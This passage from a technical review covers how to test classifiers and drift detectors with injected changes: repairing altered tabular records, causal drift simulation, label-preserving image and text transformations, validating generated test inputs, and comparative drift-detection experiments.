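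If the change represents a rise in wages, the ratio has to be 25% and the label has to be rechecked. A borrower who repaid while earning $60,000 would presumably also have repaid on $72,000 if prices and debts had stayed the same. Some borrowers who defaulted might have repaid on the higher income, so keeping all the old labels would probably overstate defaults. If living costs rose along with wages, some borrowers who repaid might have defaulted instead.

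The tester can calculate how much doubts about the old labels could affect the measured accuracy. Suppose a window contains 850 repayers and 150 defaulters, all with their incomes raised. The classifier predicts repayment for 800 of the repayers and 90 of the defaulters. With the old labels, it is right about 800 + 60 = 860 borrowers, so its accuracy is 86%. If the repayers' labels are still correct but any of the defaulters might have repaid, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if the classifier is wrong about all 150 defaulters, to 95%, if it is right about all of them. If this range is too wide to be useful, the tester can instead report how many predictions changed, which doesn't require labels, or give more weight to real borrowers with higher incomes, whose outcomes are known.

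### A procedure for repairing altered records

The loan example suggests five steps for a change in the world:

1. **Ranges.** Check that every altered value has the right type and is within its permitted range. Cutting high incomes back to the maximum creates an artificial cluster there, while deleting those records removes the highest earners, so the tester should report how many records either step affects.
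2. **Integrity rules.** List the rules that involve the altered column and find the ones that the new record breaks.
3. **Derived fields.** Recalculate totals, ratios and payments from the columns they depend on, then check the rules again.
4. **Dependencies.** Decide which other columns would have changed in reality. A lender might offer a lower interest rate to someone with a higher income, for example, which would also lower the monthly payment. No fixed formula determines this, so the tester has to state the assumption.
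5. **Label review.** Keep the label, replace it using knowledge of the domain, or mark it as uncertain.

For a measurement fault, the tester should make only the corrections that the real system would make.

Software can help find the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns rules linking features or records from data and expresses them as denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that can't all hold at once. For example, one rule might be that two loans with the same amount, interest rate and term can't have different monthly payments.

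Learned rules may reject real records or accept impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both kinds of error. They also allow a rule to have a few exceptions in the data it is learned from, so that a few malformed records don't keep them from finding a useful rule.

Their system then uses a solver to change altered records until they satisfy the rules. An auditor who does the same should keep the injected value fixed. Otherwise the solver could resolve the inconsistent debt-to-income ratio by changing the income back to $60,000, which would remove the drift. The auditor should also list the columns that the event can't affect. A rise in wages, for instance, can't change an applicant's date of birth. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) uses the term "mutability constraints" for limits on which features can change.

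### How often altered records break the rules

Most of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are records that software has altered to make a classifier fail. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) found that up to 82% of adversarial examples in network traffic and phishing data broke the rules of their domain. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, cites a violation rate of up to 99% among generated samples. It also found that studies enforced relations between features less often than any other kind of constraint.

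These percentages don't predict the effect of a simple change to one column. If a tester multiplies every income by 1.2 without updating the debt-to-income ratios, the ratio will be wrong for every borrower who has debt. If the tester recalculates the ratios, no record will break this rule.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show how much impossible values can affect a test. They altered 1,000 records of network traffic to attack a classifier that used four features. Two of these were categories, stored as columns containing a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. One attack, HopSkipJump, changed 81.8% of the classifier's answers, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns meant to hold only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues converted the altered values back into valid categories and whole numbers, the attack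 changed only 42.9% of the answers. For Boundary Attack, the figure fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

The classifier was still vulnerable to valid changes. A third method, A2PM, took the table's structure into account while altering the records and changed 89.2% of the classifier's answers. Repairing a record after altering it can undo much of a harmful change, so an auditor who repairs records should measure the size of the change again before testing the classifier. Silva and colleagues checked only the values within each feature and left relations between features for future work, so some records they counted as valid may still have been impossible.

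Researchers disagree about whether domain rules protect a classifier. Sheatsley found that enforcing them raised accuracy under attack by up to 34%, and concluded that they make successful attacks much harder. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a better attack under the same kind of learned rules and succeeded on 87.6% of records, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work. The A2PM result also suggests that a low success rate may mean the attack searched poorly for valid changes.

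### Faults that a system misses

Injected faults also test the checks that should stop bad records before they reach the classifier. In one test, software had inferred most of the checking rules from the training data. Schelter and colleagues applied 250 random corruptions to the inputs of a model that predicted whether video game reviews were helpful. They counted a corruption as harmful if it lowered the model's AUROC, originally 0.788, by more than 3%.

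| | Rules raised an alarm | Rules raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful corruption | 88 | 48 |
| Harmless corruption | 39 | 75 |

The rules missed 48 of 136 harmful corruptions, or 35%. They missed one that multiplied star ratings by a constant because they checked the rating's type but not its range. The 39 alarms at harmless corruptions may still be useful, since they may reveal a fault that will cause harm later.

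The rules caught random noise in the star ratings only because the noise turned whole numbers into decimals. A real error that recorded four stars as two would still produce a whole number. A tester who adds noise without rounding the result may therefore overestimate how well a check works.

The effect of missing values depends on the column. In a second experiment, Schelter and colleagues deleted between 1% and 99% of the values in four columns used to predict whether someone had a high income. Deleting the type of employer made almost no difference, while deleting marital status had the largest effect. They tried filling the gaps with a placeholder, the most common value, or a prediction from another model, but no method was best in every case.

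*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied the loss of whole columns on 12 prediction tasks. It replaced the values in each missing column with the column's average in the training data or its most common category. On tasks with two classes, LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model, lost an average of 6.5% of its performance when a fifth of the columns were missing, 19.2% when two-fifths were missing, and 35.3% when all were missing. With all columns missing, every record was identical, so the model gave the same answer each time. The loss grew roughly in proportion to the importance of the missing columns, measured by correlation.

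They chose averages because zeros would introduce an additional, artificial shift. But the programmer who replaced missing ages with zero caused that kind of shift in a real system. An auditor testing a deployed classifier should therefore fill missing values the same way the deployed system does.

Such results don't transfer easily between systems. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026), which concerns errors in training data, notes that the same type of error can affect different models and datasets very differently.

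### Rotating informative and uninformative features

A good test of a drift detector includes changes that harm the classifier and similar changes that don't. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, created both kinds of change by moving values between columns. The earlier method they built on chose the columns at random, and its results were erratic because some choices affected the classifier much more than others.

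Sethi and Kantardzic first ranked the features by information gain, which is how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. They shuffled the records to remove any existing drift and trained a classifier on data from the first half. In the second half, they rotated the values of either the top or the bottom quarter of the features in the records of one class. For example, if the selected features are 1, 5 and 7, the value of feature 7 moves to feature 1, the value of feature 1 to feature 5, and the value of feature 5 to feature 7.

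| Dataset | Accuracy before rotation | Top quarter rotated | Bottom quarter rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 77.6% | 95.3% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.6% | 60.1% | 99.9% |
| Musk | 91.9% | 82.7% | 90.1% |
| Wine | 100% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Bank | 83.2% | 56.2% | 84.7% |
| Adult | 85.2% | 58.6% | 85.4% |

Rotating the most informative features lowered accuracy by between 9 and 40 percentage points. Rotating the least informative ones changed it by less than two points, so this served as a test for false alarms. In that test, a detector that compared feature distributions raised 12 alarms, with at least one on each of the six datasets. Sethi and Kantardzic's own detector, which tracks how many records are close to the classifier's decision boundary, raised none. It also detected the rotation of the most informative features on all six datasets, with one false alarm.

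Rotating the bottom quarter of the ranking can still lower accuracy, as it did by 1.8 points on the first digit dataset and on Musk. Information gain scores each feature separately, so it can give a low score to a feature that is useful only in combination with others. The tester should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy after either rotation.

Rotation can also produce impossible records, even when every feature is scaled to a range from 0 to 1 so that the moved values remain in a valid format. After conversion to numbers, the Adult dataset has 65 columns, many of which represent a single category, so a rotation could give someone two marital statuses or none.

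An ordinary programming error wouldn't affect only one class, because the program doesn't know the labels of incoming records. A change confined to one class is more like spammers changing their methods while other people's emails stay the same. Rotation is realistic in changing only one class, but not in how it changes that class's records.

### Changing one mechanism in a causal model

Correcting every dependent column by hand is difficult when there are many, but a causal model can do some of the work. It consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and an equation that calculates each variable from its causes and random noise. If the tester changes the equation for income, the model generates new incomes, then new debt-to-income ratios, and then new repayment outcomes. If the model is correct, the dependent values and the label stay consistent with the new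 incomes.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built such a model from a survey of mental health among technology workers. They used an algorithm to infer the graph from statistical independence between variables, with some common-sense restrictions, such as that nothing in the survey could cause a person's age. They then fitted the equations and checked that the generated data resembled the real survey. An XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, was 0.796 on both the real and the generated data.

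Their main scenario assumed that workers became less likely to seek treatment when their mental health interfered with their work. To simulate this, they reduced the strength of the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps:

β′ = (1 + δ)·β,

where β is the original strength and δ falls from 0 to −0.5. At the end, the link was half as strong as before. Accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 70.2%, and precision from 78.3% to 68.8%.

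Lafrance and colleagues set 70% as the lowest acceptable precision and estimated that the classifier's precision would fall below it once the link was about 35% weaker. In 50 repetitions, the 95% interval for the 35% figure ran from 21% to 44%, so they describe it as a rough estimate.

Weakening the link changes only the equation for the label, so it is a pure concept change. The main experiment therefore didn't test the advantage of changing dependent features together.

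To check that the inputs were stable, Lafrance and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to all 22 features at each of 21 stages, including the start. At nine stages, at least one feature differed from the reference data at the 5% level. They attribute these differences to chance, since about 5% of 462 tests should give such a result. But age differed significantly at eight of the nine stages, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests. The weakened link can't have caused this, because the model generates age independently of everything else. The distance for age was already 0.063 before any weakening and stayed between 0.055 and 0.089, so the simulated ages probably differed slightly from the reference data throughout. An auditor can check for such a mismatch by comparing several simulated samples without drift to the reference data.

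Lafrance and colleagues also compared their method with shuffling the answers about interference among respondents, which keeps the distribution of the column but breaks its relation to every other column. Precision was 54.5% when they shuffled all the answers and 68.8% when they halved the strength of the causal link. They conclude that the causal change produces a different and more realistic kind of failure. But the size of the difference depends on how much shuffling is compared with a given change in the link's strength. When they shuffled half the answers, precision was 70.1%, close to the 68.8% for the halved link.

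An important feature doesn't always create a weakness of this kind. Lafrance and colleagues also weakened the links from the classifier's four next most important features by up to half, and precision never stayed below the 70% limit. The feature in the main scenario was about six times as important as the next one, so the ranking did at least identify the greatest weakness.

The results also depend on the causal graph. Lafrance and colleagues repeated the main scenario with three other graphs, including one with a deliberately implausible link, and found breaking points between 30% and 40%. This is reassuring for the main scenario, but every graph had to include the link they weakened, and a mistake elsewhere could have had little effect on the result. Changing a feature further back in the graph would be a harder test, because a wrong or missing link could alter the wrong columns or leave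 the label unchanged.

The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. In loan data, job security might raise both income and the chance of repayment. A model that omitted job security could overstate the effect of income on repayment. If the auditor simulated a rise in income, too many defaulters would become repayers in the simulated data, even if every record satisfied the integrity rules.

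## Transformations meant to leave the label unchanged

The last of the six IBM methods uses only changes that shouldn't affect the label, such as rotating a photograph of a dog, so the tester can keep the original label and run the test on the deployed classifier. By contrast, a tester who raises the incomes in a loan table has to work out which outcomes would have changed too.

Let T_s be a transformation applied at strength s, such as a rotation by s degrees. The label is invariant over a range of strengths if

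y(T_s(x)) = y(x)

for every record x and every s in the range, where y(x) is the label a competent person would give to x. This is a fact about the task, whichever classifier is in use. The tester then checks whether the classifier's answer also stays the same. If the label is invariant and the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the tester can find errors even in records without labels. If the label isn't invariant, the new answer may be correct, but the test will count it as an error.

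### How far a transformation can go

How far an image can be rotated without changing its label depends on what it shows. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog at any angle. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a turn of 10 degrees, but half a turn makes it a 9. Somewhere in between, people can't confidently say which digit it is, so the image has no meaningful label. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label after half a turn, but a 4 no longer looks like a digit. A tester who rotates a set of digits therefore needs either a range of angles that is safe for every digit or a separate range for each.

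Whether other transformations leave the label unchanged also depends on the task. Mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change its label, but mirroring the letter b turns it into a d. Changing the colours doesn't affect the label for most animals, but it does for traffic lights.

Changes that are each acceptable alone can also alter an input too much when combined. Riccio and Tonella point out that some test image generators limit the size of each change but not the total, so small changes can add up to an unrecognisable picture. The tester should therefore check the finished image, not just the settings of each step.

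### Rewriting text

CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, applies the same idea to text. In its invariance tests, the tester rewrites a sentence in a way that shouldn't change the classifier's answer and checks whether it does. For example, a complaint about a flight to Paris is still a complaint if the tester changes the city to Lyon. But the same edit changes the correct answer for a classifier that identifies the destination.

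The strength of a rewrite is harder to define than the angle of a rotation. The number of altered characters is a poor measure, because changing "not" to "now" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Paraphrases can also shift the meaning slightly. Replacing "dreadful" with "disappointing" keeps a review negative but might raise it from one star to two, so the same paraphrase may preserve the correct label for a classifier with two classes but change it for one with five.

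A person can usually tell by reading a rewritten sentence whether its label still applies, but can't do the same for an altered loan application. For tabular data, the tester has to rely on changes that by definition can't affect the outcome, such as giving the application a new reference number.

### Transformations already in the training data

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, became the standard set of transformed images. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital flaws such as compression artefacts to ImageNet's validation images, each at five strengths. If a classifier was trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet-C shows how well it handles types of flaws that were absent from its training data.

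Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer shows how well a model copes with unfamiliar images if the model was trained on a huge, largely unfiltered collection of web images. They searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital flaws. A model such as CLIP may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it trained on similar images.

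Developers also transform training images on purpose. For one comparison in *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on rescaled, rotated and flipped images. If an auditor rotated test images for such a classifier within the same range, high accuracy would confirm that the training had worked, but it would reveal little about how the classifier handles changes the developers hadn't anticipated. The auditor should ask which transformations the developers used and, if the classifier was built on web images, should assume that the training data included common corruptions.

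A drift detector can have the same advantage. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tested monitoring software on a stream of CIFAR images in which one of the planted drifts was a sudden increase in corruption. They had used synthetic drift to fit the part of the software that estimates which type of drift is happening. If they used the same corruptions for fitting and testing, the result may not carry over to others.

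Li and colleagues responded to the problem by inventing six distortions that should be rare on the web:

- rebuilding the image as a mosaic of smaller pictures with similar colours
- shifting strips of the image sideways and displacing its colours
- redrawing it as bent vertical lines
- covering it with geometric shapes
- adding patches of other images, like stickers
- brightening and darkening it in a checkerboard pattern

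They applied these distortions to ImageNet photographs, which they had sorted into 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat". They removed photographs that showed objects from two categories, so that each label was clear before the distortion.

They give several kinds of evidence that the new images are less familiar to models trained on web images. One is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the features a network extracts from them. The distance from the web images was about 70 for the new set and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models were also less accurate on the new set, and their accuracy varied more. Across nine models pretrained on web images, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other benchmarks.

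The lower accuracy is weak evidence of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues set the highest strength of each distortion at the point where either people or a standard network did no better than chance, so the images were bound to be hard. The distance between collections is better evidence because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

Nineteen students also classified distorted images in 11,400 laboratory trials. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and another two seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best of these observers, so some distorted images contain enough information for a model to identify an object that people miss, at least at a glance. When a distortion is too strong for people, a correct answer still counts in the classifier's favour because the original photograph is known, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret because the image may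 no longer contain enough information to identify the object.

### Rankings at different strengths

A test at one strength can give a misleading comparison between classifiers. Dünkel and colleagues studied this with an image generator that can add a gradually increasing amount of, for example, snow to a picture. They trained a small set of extra weights for each combination of class and change, and added these to the generator's own weights after multiplying them by s:

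new weights = original weights + s × extra weights.

Raising s from 0 to 2.5 with the same random starting point adds more and more snow to nearly the same picture. The extra weights are switched off during the first quarter of generation, when the layout is set, so that mainly the appearance changes. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes: eight styles, such as cartoon or painting, and six kinds of weather or airborne dust.

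The ranking of the classifiers depended on both the type of change and its strength. A standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the other designs when the painting style was weak, but more when it was strong. With the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues counted two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlapped, but they used intervals of only one standard error, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking.

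Their published accuracies, averaged over all 14 changes, also contain a clear reversal.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | Average over all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |

ConvNeXt has the highest average accuracy, but CLIP is the most accurate of the three at the greatest strength, so a team that expects heavy snow would choose a different model from one that expects light snow.

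The way the images were selected may have favoured CLIP. Dünkel and colleagues used an automatic filter to discard pictures that no longer showed the right class, and two of its four checks measured how well CLIP matched the picture to the class name. Pictures that CLIP couldn't recognise were therefore more likely to be discarded. The researchers kept models trained on ImageNet out of the filter to avoid favouring the classifiers they were testing, and the same concern applies to CLIP.

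Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. With snow, the failure points were spread over a wide range of strengths, but with the cartoon style most were around 1.5. They suggest that classifiers may have started to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. It is hard to call that answer a mistake when the picture is a cartoon of a fox, so a change of style can give an image a second defensible label while the first still applies.

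### How often generated images change class

In Riccio and Tonella's study, the five programs kept changing an image until the classifier's prediction changed. For digits and house numbers, the 220 assessors could choose any of the ten digits or say that the image showed none. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of images that people judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those that kept their original label.

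| Program | What it changes | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs of pizza (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting, or patches of the image | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a generator draws the image | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | The inner layers of a generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
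| DeepJanus | The curves that make up the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Every handwritten digit that Sinvad produced was valid, but only 58% kept their original label. For house numbers, the five programs preserved the label in an average of only 38% of their valid images. Most of Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but 91% of the valid ones no longer showed the original digit.

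In this study, every digit and house number started as a 5 and every photograph as a pizza, and other classes may be easier or harder to change. Each program produced 100 images for each digit task and only 20 for pizza. Two assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the assessors disagreed about validity. This matters most for house numbers, where the assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of each program's images. Both assessors accepted 296 of the 500 house numbers, which is 59% of the total but 81% of those on which they agreed.

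The programs also kept only images that the classifier appeared to get wrong, which raises the share of images with changed labels. Suppose a transformation changes the label of 2% of images, and the classifier correctly follows every change. On the other 98%, it makes a mistake 3% of the time. Out of 1,000 images, 20 then count as errors because their labels changed, and about 29 are real errors. Changed labels make up about 40% of the apparent errors, although they affect only 2% of the images. The 38% for house numbers therefore means that a tester who searches for errors may find mostly changed labels, not that an ordinary transformation would change most labels.

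*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, a later study with 364 assessors, confirms this with newer image generators. It used the same search program with variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. The program altered the code that the generator turns into an image, in either small or large steps, until the classifier's prediction changed. The table adds up the published counts for all three generators with large steps.

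| Task | Apparent errors | Valid images | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 282 | 175 | 90 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 244 | 78 | 27 |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 195 | 88 | 46 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 186 | 167 | 78 |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 197 | 179 | 122 |

Human assessors confirmed only 363 of the 1,104 apparent errors (33%) as valid images with their original label. The rest include images on which the two assessors disagreed, so some of those may also have been real errors.

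No generator was best at everything. On handwritten digits, the GAN produced 42 confirmed errors and the diffusion model 12. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced 37 and the GAN five, a ratio of about seven. The paper's text gives this ratio as 32, which is the difference between the two counts.

Some of these labels may have been wrong from the start. The GANs and diffusion models created starting images for a requested class, and the program accepted each image if the classifier assigned it to that class. If a generator produced an unconvincing teddy bear and the classifier accepted it, the classifier could have been correcting that mistake when it later changed the label.

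The paper found no clear evidence that larger steps made images less valid or less likely to keep their labels. People confirmed 38% of the apparent errors produced with small steps and 33% of those produced with large ones. But a larger step size doesn't necessarily mean a larger total change. The program could take up to 250 rounds of steps and doubled the step size whenever it stopped making progress, so many small steps could move an image as far from the original as a few large ones.

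### Automated validity checks

Checking every image by hand takes a lot of work, so testers would like software to do it. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, and rejects a new image as invalid if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. DAIV sets the threshold by comparing training images with unrelated ones, while SelfOracle needs only the training images and a chosen false-alarm rate.

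The 84% pass rate mentioned earlier comes from these two programs, which agreed with people's judgements 78% of the time. People judged most of the images valid, so a program could score well by rejecting very little. According to the study's counts, assessors agreed on 914 images and found 819 of them valid, so a program that accepted everything would have matched them on 90%. Of the 95 images that people rejected, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, and all of these were house numbers.

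The errors came from the method. The handwritten digits in the training data have a completely black background, so both programs rejected most of the valid DeepXplore digits, whose backgrounds were partly grey. They also accepted all 18 DeepXplore digits that people rejected. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and nearly uniform images may be easy to reconstruct. On ImageNet, whose photographs vary greatly, the networks could reconstruct almost anything, and both programs accepted every image.

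Neither program checks whether the label is still correct. If a transformation turns a 5 into a clear 3, the image looks just like the training data, so both programs would accept it with the wrong label.

The filter in *CNS-Bench* checks whether each picture shows the intended class. It compares the picture with the class name, and compares the picture's features with those of the version without snow or other changes. It discards a picture if at least two of its four checks fail. Dünkel and colleagues tested this filter and a simpler one, which only compares the picture with the class name, on pictures that people had labelled.

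| | Filter based on class name | Filter with four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the wrong class that it removed | 90% | 88% |
| Good pictures that it removed by mistake | 36% | 12% |
| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 88% |

A filter's mistakes can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. Without a filter, ResNet-50 appeared much less accurate because some pictures no longer showed the class on their label. With the simpler filter, it appeared too robust because the filter had also removed many difficult but valid pictures. With the four checks, its accuracy fell by about as much as it did on pictures that people had selected.

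### How changed labels inflate the error rate

Let c be the share of transformed records whose true label has changed, e the classifier's error rate on the rest, and k the share of changed records for which it still gives the old label. If the tester scores every answer against the old label,

measured error = (1 − c)·e + c·(1 − k).

Suppose a transformation changes the true class of 10% of the records and the classifier assigns all of them their new class, so k is zero. If it is wrong on 5% of the remaining records, it is wrong on 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of all records. The measured error is 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%, because the correct answers on the changed records are scored against the original labels and count as errors.

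This can also rank a worse classifier above a better one. Suppose a second classifier is wrong on 10% of the unchanged records and recognises only half of the changes. Its measured error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%, so it looks slightly better than the first, although it is worse on both kinds of record.

A tester who knows c but not k can still bound the error rate on the unchanged records. It lies between (m − c)/(1 − c) and m/(1 − c), where m is the measured error, or between zero and the upper limit if m is smaller than c. In the example, the range is 5% to about 16%, which is too wide to be much use. Reducing c is better than correcting for it afterwards.

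The more accurate the classifier, the smaller c has to be. If 1% of labels change and the classifier predicts the new labels, an error rate of 5% is measured as about 6%, but an error rate of 0.5% is measured as 1.5%, three times the true rate. A confidence detector doesn't use labels, so changed labels don't affect its result.

### Setting limits by human review

The tester can set a limit on a transformation's strength by applying it to a sample of records at several strengths and asking people what they see. Dünkel and colleagues, for example, started with 2,966 labelled pictures that showed the right class, then added snow or a cartoon style at increasing strength. If several classifiers easily recognised a picture, it counted as correct without review; otherwise, two people judged it. In a separate review of the finished benchmark, people recorded whether they could clearly see the intended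 change.

| Strength | Pictures no longer counted as showing the class | Pictures in which the change was clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 7.6% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 15.8% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 28.9% | 84% |

The columns come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no single strength works well. At 1.0, nearly all the pictures keep their class, but three-quarters of them don't clearly show the change, so high accuracy proves little. At 2.0, the change is usually clear, but about one picture in six no longer belongs to its original class. A tester therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on strength, and may still have to remove individual pictures within those limits.

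Dünkel and colleagues kept a picture only if it passed their filter at every strength, which left 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures they had generated. They therefore tested each classifier on the same scenes at every strength, so differences between scenes couldn't explain the loss of accuracy.

They then had two people check each of 300 randomly chosen pictures from the finished benchmark, and found three that showed the wrong class. This 1% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. It also combines all the strengths. If the sample contained 50 pictures at each of the six strengths and all three failures were at the highest, the failure rate there would be 6%. Reviewing a separate sample at each strength is safer, with extra records from easily confused classes, such as 6 and 9.

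The number of records to review depends on the share of changed labels that the tester can accept. If reviewers find no changed labels among n randomly chosen records, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This upper bound is about 3% for 100 records and 1% for 300.

The wording of the question also matters. The people who labelled pictures for Dünkel and colleagues knew the intended class and decided whether the picture showed it, wholly or partly. Someone told to look for a fox may see one in a picture that others would call a dog. Riccio and Tonella's assessors had to choose among all ten digits, which is a stricter test. Reviewers should not know the original label or the classifier's answer, and they should be able to say that they can't tell. Including some unaltered records shows how often people disagree with the labels even without a transformation, which may be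 often for blurry house numbers.

After the test, reviewers should also check the apparent errors, where changed labels are most common. In the example with a measured error of 14.5%, a test on 1,000 records produces 145 apparent errors. Reviewers would find that 100 of those records had changed class, leaving 45 real errors among the 900 unchanged records, which is the true error rate of 5%. They would miss changed records for which the classifier wrongly kept the old label, because the test counts those answers as correct. Reviewers can find those records only in the random sample.

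## Experiments that run several kinds of injected drift on the same detectors

The thresholds in the earlier sections come from different classifiers, window sizes and detectors, so they can't show which kinds of drift are generally hard to detect. A fairer comparison injects several kinds of drift into the same data and runs the same detectors on all of them.

### Altered images and missing classes

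Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an early comparison of this kind with MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Their detectors reduce each image to a short list of numbers and apply a two-sample test. Of the reductions they tried, the classifier's own outputs worked best overall. This detector runs a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores for each of the ten classes. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. The detector raises an alarm if any of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10. Dividing the limit by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

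They applied each change to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, drew samples of between 10 and 10,000 test images, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. They also ran the detectors on unaltered images to check for false alarms. The table gives the share of trials in which the detector based on class scores found the change.

| Injected change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
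|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise (standard deviation 1) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium noise (standard deviation 10) | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Strong noise (standard deviation 100) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small rotations, displacements and zooms | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Large rotations, displacements and zooms | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Removal of images of one class | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
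| Medium image changes plus removal of one class | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each figure combines 30 trials, one for each combination of two datasets, three fractions and five splits. The 0.97 for large image changes is therefore 29 of 30 trials, and the 0.40 for class removal is 12 of 30, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The low figure for faint noise may not be a weakness. If the noise is on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a standard deviation of 1 is invisible to people and probably has little effect on the classifier's answers, so failing to detect it would probably do users no harm.

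For the class removal, the testers took images of one class out of the test window, not out of the training data. If the class has share π and the testers remove a fraction δ of it, the distance between baseline and window is

πδ(1 − π)/(1 − πδ)

times the distance between that class and the others. With ten equal classes, the result is at most 0.009 when a tenth of the class is missing, 0.047 when half is missing, and 0.100 when all of it is. With the correction for ten tests, the detector's threshold is about 0.057 for a baseline of 10,000 images and a window of 1,000, and about 0.024 for 10,000 images in each.

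By this calculation, the detector should usually find only the complete removal with a window of 1,000 images, and should also find the removal of half the class with a window of 10,000. That would give detection rates of one-third and two-thirds, close to the 0.40 and 0.70 in the table. The 0.40 is therefore probably an average of one removal that the detector nearly always found and two that it nearly always missed, rather than a 40% chance of detecting each one.

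### Which signal the detector receives

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran part of this experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, using detectors that work on the images themselves. Their detection rates were close to the original ones, differing by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. When they removed images of one class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each pixel had a median p-value of at least 0.39 at every sample size up to 1,000. The median fell below 0.05 only at 10,000 images, and only when half or all of the class was missing. A kernel test, which compares whole images instead of single pixels, needed 500 images to reach significance when the entire class was missing. With partial removals, it had still not reached significance in the typical trial at 1,000 images, the largest sample they used for this test.

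The pixel tests have two disadvantages here. A good classifier's score for the digit 0 separates zeros from other digits almost completely, but no single pixel does. The Bonferroni correction is also much stricter for the 784 pixels of a digit or the 3,072 values of a colour picture than for ten class scores.

The gap is even wider for adversarial noise. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the tests on single pixels and on random combinations of pixels detected none of the adversarial changes, and the kernel test detected 7%. Rabanser and colleagues had detected 83% across both datasets using class scores. Adversarial noise barely alters the pixels but is designed to change the classifier's answer, so its effect appears in the outputs. How hard a type of drift is to detect therefore depends on the signal the detector receives.

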